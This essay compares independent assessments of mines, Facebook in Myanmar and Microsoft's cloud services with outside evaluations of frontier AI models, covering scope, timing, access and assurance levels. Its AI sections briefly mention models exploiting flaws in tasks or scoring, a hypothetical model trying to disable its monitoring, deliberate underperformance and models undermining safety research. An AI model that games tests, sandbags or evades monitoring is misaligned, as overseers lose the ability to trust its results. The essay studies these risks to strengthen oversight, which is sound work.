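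In early 2008, a group of Goldcorp's socially responsible investors, including two Swedish national pension funds, visited Guatemala and then called for an independent human rights impact assessment. Goldcorp agreed to pay for one. Under the terms described in On Common Ground's *Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (2010), a three-person steering committee would set the scope and timetable and choose the assessor. The committee had one member from the investors, one from a Guatemalan NGO and a senior Goldcorp executive, but no one from the communities around the mine.

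The committee hired On Common Ground, a consultancy in Vancouver, and soon revised the objectives on its advice to make clear that the purpose was to improve Goldcorp's respect for human rights, not its ability to operate profitably in Guatemala. The assessors decided whom to interview, except that the mine's managers helped arrange group interviews with employees. Goldcorp could not edit the report, but the committee could declare facts confidential and did so once.

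However, the committee also chose the main instrument, a checklist of more than 300 questions from the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The checklist is meant for checking whether a company complies with human rights standards, not for finding out what has happened to people. It had few indicators on the rights of indigenous peoples, a central issue at Marlin, so the assessors did extra legal research. They judged 243 questions relevant and rated 217 of those yellow, because they gave a red or green rating only when every indicator for a question pointed the same way. Readers could not have learned much from ratings that were 89% yellow. In any case, only Goldcorp could see the detailed ratings, because the questions were proprietary.

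The assessment covered the mine from the time Glamis Gold, its previous owner, began operating it until its eventual closure. It left out exploration by Goldcorp's affiliates elsewhere in Guatemala and, for the most part, the mine's suppliers. The assessors chose seven subjects based on what people told them: consultation, the environment, labour, land purchases, economic and social investment, security, and access to remedy. People raised conflict more often than any other concern, with just over half mentioning it, and the assessors treated it as background to all seven subjects.

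#### The change of scope in 2009

On Common Ground had planned to let local people help design and oversee the work. But the assessment became a proxy for the national argument over mining, and meetings about whether to take part led to threats of violence. The assessors feared they were putting participants at risk. In May 2009, the committee accepted that a full impact assessment was impossible. The assessors would instead review policies, documents and expert sources, and interview anyone willing. They dropped the word "impact" from the title, and the committee cancelled the planned peer review.

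The assessors interviewed 213 local people, but only 35 lived in Sipacapa, and about 10 of those worked at the mine. The groups most opposed to the mine declined to take part. On Common Ground admits on the first page of its introduction that the views of Sipacapa's people and of the mine's local critics are not fully included. It also reports that only a small percentage of the nearly 350 people it talked to wanted the mine to close. That percentage is weak evidence of local opinion, because the people most likely to want closure had declined to take part.

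#### What the assessors found

The assessors distinguished between an "infringement", where the company's action had demonstrably made someone's rights worse, and a "failure to respect", where its inaction had done so or might do so. The second category mattered because the mine kept poor records. For example, it had not given workers proper medical tests when it hired them, so the assessors could not establish whether the work had made anyone ill. They could still report the missing tests as a failure to respect. If infringement had been the only adverse category, the lack of records would have protected the company.

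The most serious findings concerned labour. There was reasonable evidence that in 2006 the mine had retaliated against employees who tried to form a union, in some cases by dismissing them, and workers still feared retaliation. The mine also paid people differently for the same work without objective reasons.

The environmental findings were mixed. The assessors found no evidence that the mine had infringed the right to water, and most of its technical management met good industry standards. But the mine had not completed a survey of local water sources five years after someone first pointed out the gap. Studies of cracked houses nearby ruled out every reasonable explanation except blasting or heavy traffic, though they did not prove that either had caused the damage. The assessors recommended that the company repair the houses, rebuild them or compensate the owners. They were most critical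 of the plans for closing the mine, for which Goldcorp had not guaranteed enough money.

Someone trying to please Goldcorp is unlikely to have written this. Even *Goldcorp fights off calls for indigenous consent* (2010), published by Mines and Communities, a website critical of the industry, called the report "partially damning" while noting the doubts about its independence. The Canadian investment firm Ethical Funds endorsed the findings and praised Goldcorp's openness, but it belonged to the investor group that had asked for the assessment.

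#### Objections and follow-up

Campaigners objected before the fieldwork began. In a statement excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Goldcorp Inc's Pre-determined Human Rights Impact Assessment to proceed in Guatemala*, they complained that nobody had consulted the communities and predicted that the assessment would legitimize the mine. Kemp and colleagues report that some NGOs never changed their minds, because they thought the executive's seat on the committee gave Goldcorp undue influence over the results.

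The findings are fairly good evidence against that charge if "results" means what the assessors wrote. The objection is stronger if it is about what the assessment asked. People in Sipacapa had voted on whether the mine should exist, but the committee asked how the mine affected human rights and whether the company's policies were adequate. Those are questions for a company that intends to keep mining. The assessors did push against this limit. According to CNCA, they called for a halt to land purchases, exploration and expansion, and Goldcorp did not comply.

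Three days after the report came out in May 2010, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend the mine. FREDEMI, a coalition of affected communities and local organisations, welcomed the request in MiningWatch Canada's *OAS Human Rights Commission Urges Suspension of Mining Activity*. The government investigated and refused, saying the mine had not harmed the environment or people's health. In December 2011 the commission withdrew its request, but told the authorities to make sure nearby communities had drinking water. The original request shows that another body was willing to consider whether mining should stop, but because the commission withdrew it, it does not prove that the assessors were too lenient.

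According to Goldcorp's own account, *Marlin*, the company published a response in June 2010 and updates in October 2010 and April 2011, and later built human rights into its management system. Its next update came in June 2017, when the mine closed. That same month, BSR's *Marlin Mine at Closure* (2017) reviewed Goldcorp's commitments under the assessment. Civil society groups counted 24 of 42 recommendations completed by then, a figure CNCA repeats but did not verify. The scope of such a review also matters, because a company may commit to less than its assessors recommended.

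### Facebook in Myanmar

BSR is a membership organisation of companies that also works as a consultancy. The year after it reviewed Marlin, it assessed Facebook's presence in Myanmar, where about 20 million people used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet. Facebook hired BSR for this assessment, which was much more widely read than the Marlin review.

Military officers, officials and some prominent monks had used the platform to spread fabricated stories about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Over 650,000 Rohingya fled the country after military attacks that included widespread killing and rape. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) summarises the findings of a UN fact-finding mission, which quoted many of the posts about the Rohingya and recommended prosecuting the military for genocide.

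BSR worked on *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) between May and September of that year. Facebook paid for the assessment and could comment on it before BSR finished, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff went to Myanmar twice, once to join meetings Facebook managed and once independently. They consulted about 60 rights-holders and other interested people, as well as Facebook employees.

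BSR found that Myanmar had moved very quickly from strict state control to mass internet use, and that many users could not tell news from rumour. It saw signs that organised groups were using fake accounts to spread hate speech for political gain, and found that a minority of users were trying to incite offline violence. BSR criticised the laws that Myanmar's authorities used to prosecute people for their posts. It advised Facebook to adopt a human rights policy, enforce its rules on misinformation and violence more strictly in Myanmar, consider preserving deleted posts as evidence, publish figures on enforcement there and prepare for the 2020 elections.

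#### What the remit left out

BSR said that its report was not a fact-finding mission on human rights violations in Myanmar, an assessment of Facebook globally or an audit. BSR had read many of Facebook's policies, but said that whether Facebook carried them out fully or effectively was "outside our scope of work". These exclusions are large, because a reader most likely wanted to know what Facebook had done while people used its platform to incite violence, and whether its rules had worked.

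*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, traces the problem to a one-word difference. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should "identify and assess" actual and potential harm. BSR's first objective was to "identify and prioritize" impacts, which the post argues let it avoid assessing the harm already done. The post finds that BSR dealt with the atrocities only briefly, did not answer the UN mission's criticisms and mostly looked to the future. It also objects that BSR considered whether Facebook had caused or contributed to harm, but not whether harm was directly linked to Facebook's products, the third possibility in the Principles.

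The choice of word is weak evidence by itself, because BSR said that it also reached conclusions about impacts, and the Principles tell companies to deal with the most severe harm first when they cannot deal with everything at once. The explicit exclusions are better evidence for the critique, as is another change in the same sentence, where BSR added "opportunities" to risks. BSR described two of its seven priorities, access to culture and standard of living, mainly as opportunities, such as helping online commerce to grow. Companies can reasonably want to know about these, but as On Common Ground noted at Marlin, a company cannot make up for human rights harm by doing good elsewhere.

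#### The defence

BSR's justifications were that carrying out its recommendations was "far more important than the assessment itself", that Facebook could not solve Myanmar's problems alone, and that others had already published thorough accounts of the country's human rights situation. Facebook released the report in November 2018 and presented it as an independent assessment. In releasing it, Alex Warofka, a product policy manager, conceded that the company had not been doing enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR had recommended more studies in high-risk countries, and Facebook also commissioned assessments for Indonesia, Cambodia and Sri Lanka.

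This is a reasonable defence of looking ahead. A small team with five months could not have repeated the UN mission's work, and people in Myanmar needed better moderation soon. But dividing the work this way left a gap. According to Opinio Juris, the UN mission asked Facebook for data on hate speech in Myanmar and did not get it. The UN investigators therefore had to examine the past without the company's data. BSR could question Facebook's staff, but its remit excluded investigating past violations. BSR's control over the text could not fill this gap, because editorial control only protects what an assessor says within its remit.

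#### The missing algorithms

Latonero and Agarwal object to the method as well as the remit. They argue that BSR did not adequately assess the most important effects of Facebook's product, and that the usual methods, which companies developed in industries such as mining and clothing, will miss much of what algorithms do. An assessor can observe the equipment and working practices that shape a mine's effects, whereas Facebook's effects depended on what people posted and on software that decided which posts others would see. Latonero and Agarwal want teams that include technical experts to examine the technology, the business model and the social setting together. They want this work to start before a product's release and continue afterwards.

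BSR's own summary supports the complaint. It mentions artificial intelligence as a way for Facebook to find posts that break its rules, but does not directly address whether Facebook's ranking helped such posts spread. It only recommends that the company research how hate speech is distributed in Myanmar. BSR therefore left its client to investigate what might have been the most useful question in the assessment. To answer it, BSR would have needed data and engineers as well as interviews. Whoever commissions an assessment has to check that the assessor has the skills and access to answer the question, because a subject can be left out of a study even when nobody has formally excluded it.

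### What AI developers ask outsiders to examine

AI developers argue that outside assessments should be "fit for purpose", with a different kind of assessment for each need. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes this case, describes members' practices and lists three purposes. Confirmation means that outsiders check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from the test results to a safety conclusion. Robustness testing means that they use their own methods or try to break through the safeguards. Supplementation means that they lend the developer expertise, for example by helping to design tests related to biological weapons.

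The Forum says supplementation is more about helping the developer's team than checking safety claims. Someone who reads only that a model "underwent third-party assessment" cannot tell whether outsiders checked the developer's work or helped with it.

There are good practical reasons for limiting what outsiders do. Few organisations can do this work, repeating it in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and details of safeguards could help attackers. The Forum therefore recommends giving assessors the minimum information they need and doing more outside testing as a model approaches a dangerous level of capability.

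OpenAI described a good example in 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. It ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review them, because few organisations outside the major developers could have run them. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to the reviewers' comments, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A separate experiment run by outsiders would probably have produced weaker evidence.

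This approach is partly circular. Models closer to a danger threshold get more outside checking, but the developer usually sets the threshold and runs the tests that measure the distance. If those tests underestimate how dangerous a model is, the outside check will be lighter. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results fall close to a threshold, but this would miss a model that the tests had wrongly placed far below it. As with the random back-checks in Gujarat, outsiders could give some models the full set of tests regardless of the developer's results.

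#### How the setup changes a score

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which of three claims they are testing: that a model can do something, that safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, or that one system does better than another. Each claim needs a different setup. A comparison of two models should give both the same tools and budget, while a test of the most a model can do should give it the best tools a capable user would have.

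A test's setup can greatly affect its result. In a UK AI Security Institute test of simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer or evaluator who chooses the smaller budget therefore partly determines the finding. OpenAI says evaluators should describe the result as a lower bound in such cases.

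The rule for what counts as success also matters. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR excluded runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI wants evaluators to publish the claim, the system they tested, its tools, the budget, the methods and their checks for distorted results, as far as security and confidentiality allow. It has since proposed much the same list as a basis for standards in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. This is good advice, and BSR's readers would have benefited from something similar, but it covers only the testing of models and safeguards. It leaves open how outsiders should judge a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its abilities. It also leaves open who decides which claims should be tested, so an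 evaluator could follow all of it and still address too narrow a question.

### The model or the whole organisation

OpenAI says that by default it gives outside assessors models it intends to release or considers ready for use, with deeper access where a test requires it. This default makes sense for protecting customers, but a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Its staff may let the model write code or run experiments with fewer safeguards than customers get. If someone stole such a model, or if it undermined the company's own safety research, the harm could start without any release.

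Another argument for auditing the whole organisation is that safety depends on what people do with test results. A test can show that a model gives dangerous advice on biology, but not whether managers would delay a profitable release because of it. Brundage and colleagues found that few outside assessments cover this. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work under stress. Similarly, BSR read Facebook's policies but did not judge how well the company carried them out.

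The four choices look like this for an AI developer:

| Choice | A narrow version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this model help a novice to make a biological weapon? | Whether managers act on the answer |
| Period | The weeks before release | Earlier internal use, and later changes to the safeguards |
| Parts of the company | The released model and its filters | Unreleased models, internal tools and the security of the model's files |
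| Standard | The developer's own danger thresholds | Whether those thresholds are adequate |

There are also serious arguments against a wide scope. An organisation-wide audit costs more, exposes more secrets and has few agreed standards. On the same budget, the assessor can only look at each subject briefly. A shallow audit of everything may mislead readers more than a thorough test of one model, because its title leads them to expect more. At Marlin, the assessors had 18 months to study a single mine and still could not reach a conclusion on several rights.

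However, a narrow question can be about a developer's internal activities rather than a model. For example, Transluce reviewed OpenAI's internal tests, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report dealt with automated research, a use of models that can take place entirely within a developer.

The scope should therefore follow the claim that the developer wants others to believe. If the developer says that a model cannot help with a certain attack, testing the model may be enough. If it says that the risk from its activities is low, the assessor needs access to everything the developer does that could create risk, including its internal use of models. For this wider claim, the assessor could begin with a quick survey of the whole organisation and then study a few subjects in depth. "Identify and prioritize" is acceptable when the assessor sets the priorities after looking at everything and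 tells readers which subjects it did not pursue.

### The condition on scope

The assessor must be able to add a question relevant to the developer's claim without needing the developer's permission. Anyone who reads the conclusion must also be able to see what the assessor did not examine and why.

Mining offers some precedent for letting assessors set their own questions. At the Amulsar mine in Armenia, according to Kemp and colleagues, the company pays the advisory panel but the panel sets its own agenda and research plan. An AI developer could reserve perhaps a tenth of the budget for questions that the assessor adds after starting work. The developer could object to a question on security grounds, but the assessor would record the objection and, if possible, look for a safer way to investigate. Employees, outside researchers and people whom the systems may harm should also be able to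 propose questions, both before the terms are final and during the work. The assessor would decide which to accept and publish its reasons. At Marlin, inviting questions early might at least have revealed that some people wanted a different inquiry altogether.

The assessor should list exclusions beside the main conclusion. On Common Ground came close to doing this when it acknowledged at the start of its introduction that voices from Sipacapa were missing. BSR was also frank about its limits, but explained most of them only after the executive summary, where many readers stop. Each entry should give the subject, who asked to leave it out, the reason, and whether anyone else is examining it. The list should also include subjects the assessor tried and failed to examine, and changes made during the assessment, such as the cancelled peer review at Marlin. Without such a list, readers may take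 the lack of a finding as reassurance, as they could have with Meta's later assessment of India, which reached no conclusion on alleged bias in content moderation.

Some developers will agree only to a fixed list of questions about one model. The assessor can still accept the job, as long as its conclusion names the model, the dates and the test conditions, and the developer does not cite the result as evidence that the whole company is safe.

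## Timing and access

Even a good question is of little use if the assessor asks it after the decision or cannot see the evidence needed to answer it. Timing and access often conflict. Before a mine opens or a developer releases a model, the company can still change its plans, but an outsider has less to observe. An outsider can observe much more later, but by then the company has already spent money on the project.

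### Most mining inquiries came late

Six of the seven mining inquiries followed a protest, a complaint, a critical report or pressure from shareholders. The complaint that led to the Cerrejón review, for example, reached the Australian authorities about six years after the attempted depopulation it concerned. Kemp and colleagues write that companies commonly tried an outside inquiry only after a dispute had become highly publicised and outgrown the mine's own complaints procedure. They add that mining companies are less willing and able to review social incidents than workplace accidents or environmental incidents, and so easily miss the chance to respond early.

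A late inquiry can still establish what happened and who is owed a remedy. The Porgera review had to come late because it examined a scheme for people who had already been harmed. But an inquiry after construction can rarely affect whether or where the company builds.

The exception was Newmont's review at its Merian mine in Suriname, which no outside event prompted. It concerned free, prior and informed consent, the principle that indigenous and tribal peoples should be able to accept or refuse a project on their land before it begins. Newmont later said it had used the lessons at another development in Suriname, where it had obtained consent. This is the company's own account, but it illustrates how a review done before any dispute may help with a later project, even if it comes too late for the one reviewed.

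*Bridging the Gap Between HRIA and Real Impact*, Christopher's presentation to a 2026 conference on impact assessment, reviewed published human rights impact assessments of mining projects from 2012 to 2025. The assessments were done before project approval, during exploration or during operation. The presentation doesn't give the number of assessments or separate results for each stage, so we can't tell from it whether early assessments worked better.

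The paper found that most of the assessments considered both actual and potential harm but tended to blur the two with phrases such as "could cause". An assessor at a working mine can find out what harm the mine has already done to people. Describing that harm as a possibility loses the main advantage of a late assessment, and may lead the company to plan prevention when it owes a remedy.

Christopher also found that assessors who spoke directly to rights-holders explained more fully which activities caused which harms, while those who relied on representatives wrote more generic descriptions. The assessments contained little about whether the company's existing systems worked. Their recommendations were often vague and rarely made anyone responsible for carrying them out, and there was little public evidence of what companies did in response. Christopher works for a consultancy that carries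 out such assessments. As with the seven inquiries, the sample leaves out anything companies kept confidential.

#### Days in the field

The Porgera assessors spent 22 days on site, compared with 180 days in the field at Marlin, and consulted people over fourteen weeks. In Newmont's earlier review of several mines, study teams spent between a few days and a week at each, although some already knew the sites. The Merian panel spent its four days meeting what it called a "limited sample" of stakeholders, and rapidly reviewed the documents. It had tried and failed to find a member from Suriname.

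These figures are a poor measure of quality by themselves. The Merian panel had a narrower subject than the Marlin assessors, who never managed to interview the mine's firmest opponents despite their time in the country. But a very short visit limits what an assessor can find. In four days, a panel will mostly meet people who are easy to reach, because people need time to hear about the inquiry and decide whether to trust it. The panel also has little time to go back and ask again when two accounts conflict.

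### A standing panel at Amulsar

A company could avoid late arrival by keeping an assessor in place for years. Lydian International tried this with an expert panel at its Amulsar gold project in Armenia, although it too started late. Lydian broke ground in 2016, according to Mining Data Online's *Amulsar Project*. *Lydian's special expert panel to monitor Armenia's Amulsar gold mine* (2017) reported that the company announced the panel in April 2017, with seven Armenian and international experts under John Harker, a specialist in responsible mining and conflict resolution. By then, opponents had asked the International Finance Corporation's ombudsman to stop funding for the project.

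Lydian picked the chair, who had to approve the other members. Nobody on the panel could have business links with Lydian or its shareholders, and the panel could remove a member who contributed too little. Under its terms, the panel was "authoritative but advisory". According to Kemp and colleagues, the panel came to see itself as almost a regulator, holding Lydian to account for its social and environmental performance.

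The panel's first report covered the year to March 2018 and was largely favourable. According to MiningSEE, it praised Lydian's work on biodiversity and its contact with communities, and made 19 recommendations, including that Lydian supervise its contractors more closely on dust and local hiring and handle complaints better. The panel also wanted academics and local people to help monitor water, dust and biodiversity. Harker explained that the mining sector's poor record had left the public with little trust in it, and that residents could use the monitoring to hold the company to its promises.

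Later in 2018, protesters blocked the roads to the mine and construction stopped. The state then ordered its own assessment. *Independent 3rd Party Assessment of the Impacts on Water Resources and Geology* (Stanforth, Hay and Khater, 2019) covered water, geology, biodiversity and air quality for Armenia's Investigative Committee. Lydian handed over more than 300 documents, totalling over 20,000 pages, according to Engineering News' *Armenia to decide on Amulsar next week*.

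The extensive documentation did not settle the argument. Roker's *Lydian permitted to proceed with Amulsar gold project* reports that in August 2019 the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said the mine did not harm the environment and could go ahead. The International Federation for Human Rights, in *Armenia* (2019), read the same assessment as confirming serious deficiencies in the mine's impact assessment and monitoring plan. The stoppage lasted for years, and in February 2023 the government signed a $250 million memorandum to revive the project.

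How the panel ended is unclear. Its mandate was due to run until 2020, but the stoppage alone does not show whether the panel finished its term, Lydian dissolved it or its members left. The panel could give advice between reports, which a one-off assessor cannot do, but no decision had to wait for that advice, and the people who wanted the mine stopped used a blockade.

### Microsoft's two reviews

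Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology twice in 2025. The reviews reached different conclusions within about four months, for reasons that can help others decide what an assessor needs to see.

The first followed an investigation by the Associated Press. According to Fortune, the agency found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced the result of an internal review and of extra fact-finding by an outside firm, which it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence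 ministry did on government cloud services from other providers.

In August, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian. Using leaked company documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, the journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but did not indicate how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its store of data to plan airstrikes. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli military denied that it was working with Microsoft to store or process data.

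The journalists described data on Microsoft's own servers, so the blind spots that Microsoft had disclosed in May do not explain what its reviewers missed.

Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees in September that the review had found evidence for parts of the journalists' account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit of the ministry. Microsoft did not look at the stored material because of its promises to customers, so the reviewers used the company's business records, such as financial accounts, internal documents, emails and messages.

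The second review therefore found a problem without opening any customer files. Its reviewers had a great advantage over the first ones because they knew which customer, service and country to look at. The first reviewers could presumably also have seen records of who was using storage in the Netherlands, but few people read such records closely without a reason. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

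Another possible reason is that employees did not tell the first reviewers everything. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) argues that Microsoft cleared itself partly because "those who knew most told the least". The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, says Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters, and that the subsidiary's head and several of its governance managers left. This makes concealment plausible, but Microsoft has not published a finding about who withheld what.

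#### What changed afterwards

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington completed its work without changing its factual findings. The company then announced five areas for improvement. It will check national-security contracts more effectively before signing them, and review how its policies apply as a project or the political situation changes. It will also look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, give staff more guidance on acceptable use, and let them report concerns anonymously through a new channel.

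Checks before and during a contract address the timing problem. The clearance review and the reporting channel may help with access, since an employee who knows about a problem may not be allowed to tell headquarters, or may be afraid to. These measures are sensible responses to what went wrong, though most were still plans when Microsoft described them.

The review left open the largest question, which was what the military had stored and how it had used the data. The Decoder points out that nobody examined this. The review also came late for the people whose calls the unit had recorded, reportedly since 2022. By the time Microsoft acted, the ministry was planning to move the data to another company's cloud, according to press reports mentioned in Microsoft's summary.

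### How long AI evaluators get

The decision at stake in outside evaluations of AI has usually been whether to release a model, and in 2025 evaluators often had very little time to influence it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators typically got days rather than weeks, although some more recent evaluations allowed longer.

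An evaluator with five days can run tests that it has already built. If the model does badly, the evaluator has to find out why. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused to try, run out of its token budget or been given a broken tool. The evaluator has to read the run records, repair the test and start again. It rarely has time to design new tests around what this model does unusually well.

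Short windows also make rare behaviour easy to miss. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model tries to disable its monitoring in one of every 1,000 runs of a certain task. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attempt in n runs is

P(miss) = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The evaluator would miss the behaviour 61% of the time with 500 runs and about 5% of the time with 3,000. Extra runs help only if the task brings out the behaviour, and finding such a task can take longer than running it.

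The most visible change in 2026 was that some evaluators began working inside developers for weeks or months, in the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. They can examine a model while the developer is still training it or using it internally. But these projects are few, and they do not guarantee a minimum testing period for each new model. It is less clear whether the usual testing periods before release have also become longer.

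Developers can fairly object that long evaluation windows take up staff time and can delay a release. One answer is for the evaluator to build and fix its tests on an unfinished version of the model, then use the last weeks to repeat them on the final version and look for differences. This would not work if late training changed the model a great deal. The evaluator would then need more time, and the developer would have a reason to want the extra tests.

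### What evaluators can see

Much of what evaluators miss depends on the kind of access they have. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With "grey-box" access, they also see some of its internal workings, and with "white-box" access, they can examine those fully and train the model further. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews among the things an auditor needs.

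| Kind of access | What it can reveal | What evaluators may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Dangerous help that ordinary users can get | Abilities hidden by refusals, filters or usage limits |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Abilities that the test prompts fail to bring out |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem | Whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
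| Internal workings and further training | Hidden abilities and weaknesses that prompts alone do not expose | What managers would do about them |
| Internal documents | Gaps in the developer's own tests, and the settings behind its results | Practices that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | Differences between written policy and daily work | What staff do not know or will not say |

Suppose a model gives useful answers to only 5 of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus. If it refused the other 95, the score reflects its refusals more than its knowledge. The evaluator then tests a version without refusals, which answers 60 of the questions well. Both results are useful, because the first measures the safeguards on the day of the test, while the second comes closer to measuring what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

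Deeper access can also save time. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers must ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model would give a dangerous reply. Some grey-box interfaces show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives a steadier estimate from fewer runs. Training the model further is a stronger test. If a little training restores an ability that the developer thought it had removed, the ability was probably only hidden.

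Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with better access, who can repeat their tests and read about the model's settings, are less likely to miss a danger or overstate one. The reduced risk of overstatement should interest a developer that fears an unfair report. Their case for wider access rests on earlier technical work and discussions with experts. They did not compare how many dangers evaluators found at each level of access, so it is hard to say how much each increase in access helps.

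One proposal sets three levels of access and information. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a large jump in ability. White-box access with comprehensive information would suit a "step-change" or a release that depends on the result. The proposal is circular in the same way as the Frontier Model Forum's approach, because the developer usually decides whether an update is minor.

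### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on the conclusion an assessor draws from the access it gets.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the developer's word, and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

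At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out deception by the developer on any matter large enough to affect the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues wrote that neither level was yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommended research and early trials to make them so.

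The levels are helpful because the same sentence can describe very different amounts of checking. "We found no evidence of unsafe internal use" might mean that an auditor read the developer's summary, or that it compared computing records with what staff said in interviews. In May 2025, Microsoft said that reviewers had interviewed employees and read documents, but it gave readers no way to judge whether the reviewers could have detected an employee who was hiding something.

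An audit can provide a high level of assurance on a poorly chosen question. For example, an auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer followed a policy, even if the policy was inadequate.

### When a finding expires

A mine changes over months and years, whereas a developer can change a model's instructions or filters in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

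A single expiry date for an audit report can be too late for some findings and too early for others. An auditor might find in March that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. If the developer replaces the filter in April to reduce false alarms, the finding is still true of the old filter, but nobody should cite it as evidence about the current product. The same audit may have found that the safety team can delay a release. That finding could stand for much longer, until, for example, the developer reorganised the team.

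A finding can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, for example when users share a new way to get past the filter or when new evidence appears. Journalists published their account less than three months after Microsoft reported "no evidence to date", and the company had not changed its service in a way that would explain the difference.

Brundage and colleagues would combine three kinds of checking. Auditors would periodically conduct in-depth examinations of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Automated tools would monitor the public system for changes in its behavior or configuration. The tools would be the cheapest part, but they can only detect the kinds of change they have been set up to detect.

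### Security objections and replies

Giving outsiders more access increases what they can leak. Charnock and colleagues list several dangers. Details of a filter could help attackers defeat it, and the word probabilities that make testing more efficient can also help someone work out the model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. Setting up safe access also takes time from the developer's staff, who may have no experience of it.

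Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can run deep tests through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the model. For documents, developers can use supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the burden on staff. More advanced cryptographic methods could reveal less to the evaluator but were still too slow or awkward for reliable use at scale.

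They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But a company that volunteers to give limited access shows only that it considers limited access worthwhile. A stronger argument is that banks, drug makers and other firms with valuable secrets already let outside inspectors in under controls like these.

In February 2026, METR described how it protects developers' secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Outside security experts advise it, and it tests or audits its security at least once a year. This account is METR's own, but it is specific enough for a developer to check.

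METR tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between them outside official statements. That is a reasonable promise to make in return for access, but it means that the people who know most about a developer's safety may be among those least free to talk about it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the official report for nearly everything they learn.

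Some confidential material belongs to customers rather than the developer. Microsoft had promised not to look at what its customers stored, and an AI developer may have made similar promises about conversations with its models. An auditor may need to study those conversations to learn how people misuse a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, or using AI to summarise material that no outsider may read. Whether a summary can be trusted depends on the instructions given to the AI, so the auditor should write or at least check them. Even without the conversations, an auditor can learn a good deal from billing and usage records, as Covington did.

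Security is a good reason to control how outside assessors view material, but a much weaker reason to deny them access entirely. A developer that refuses every safer method of access should expect readers to question its reasons.

### The conditions on timing and access

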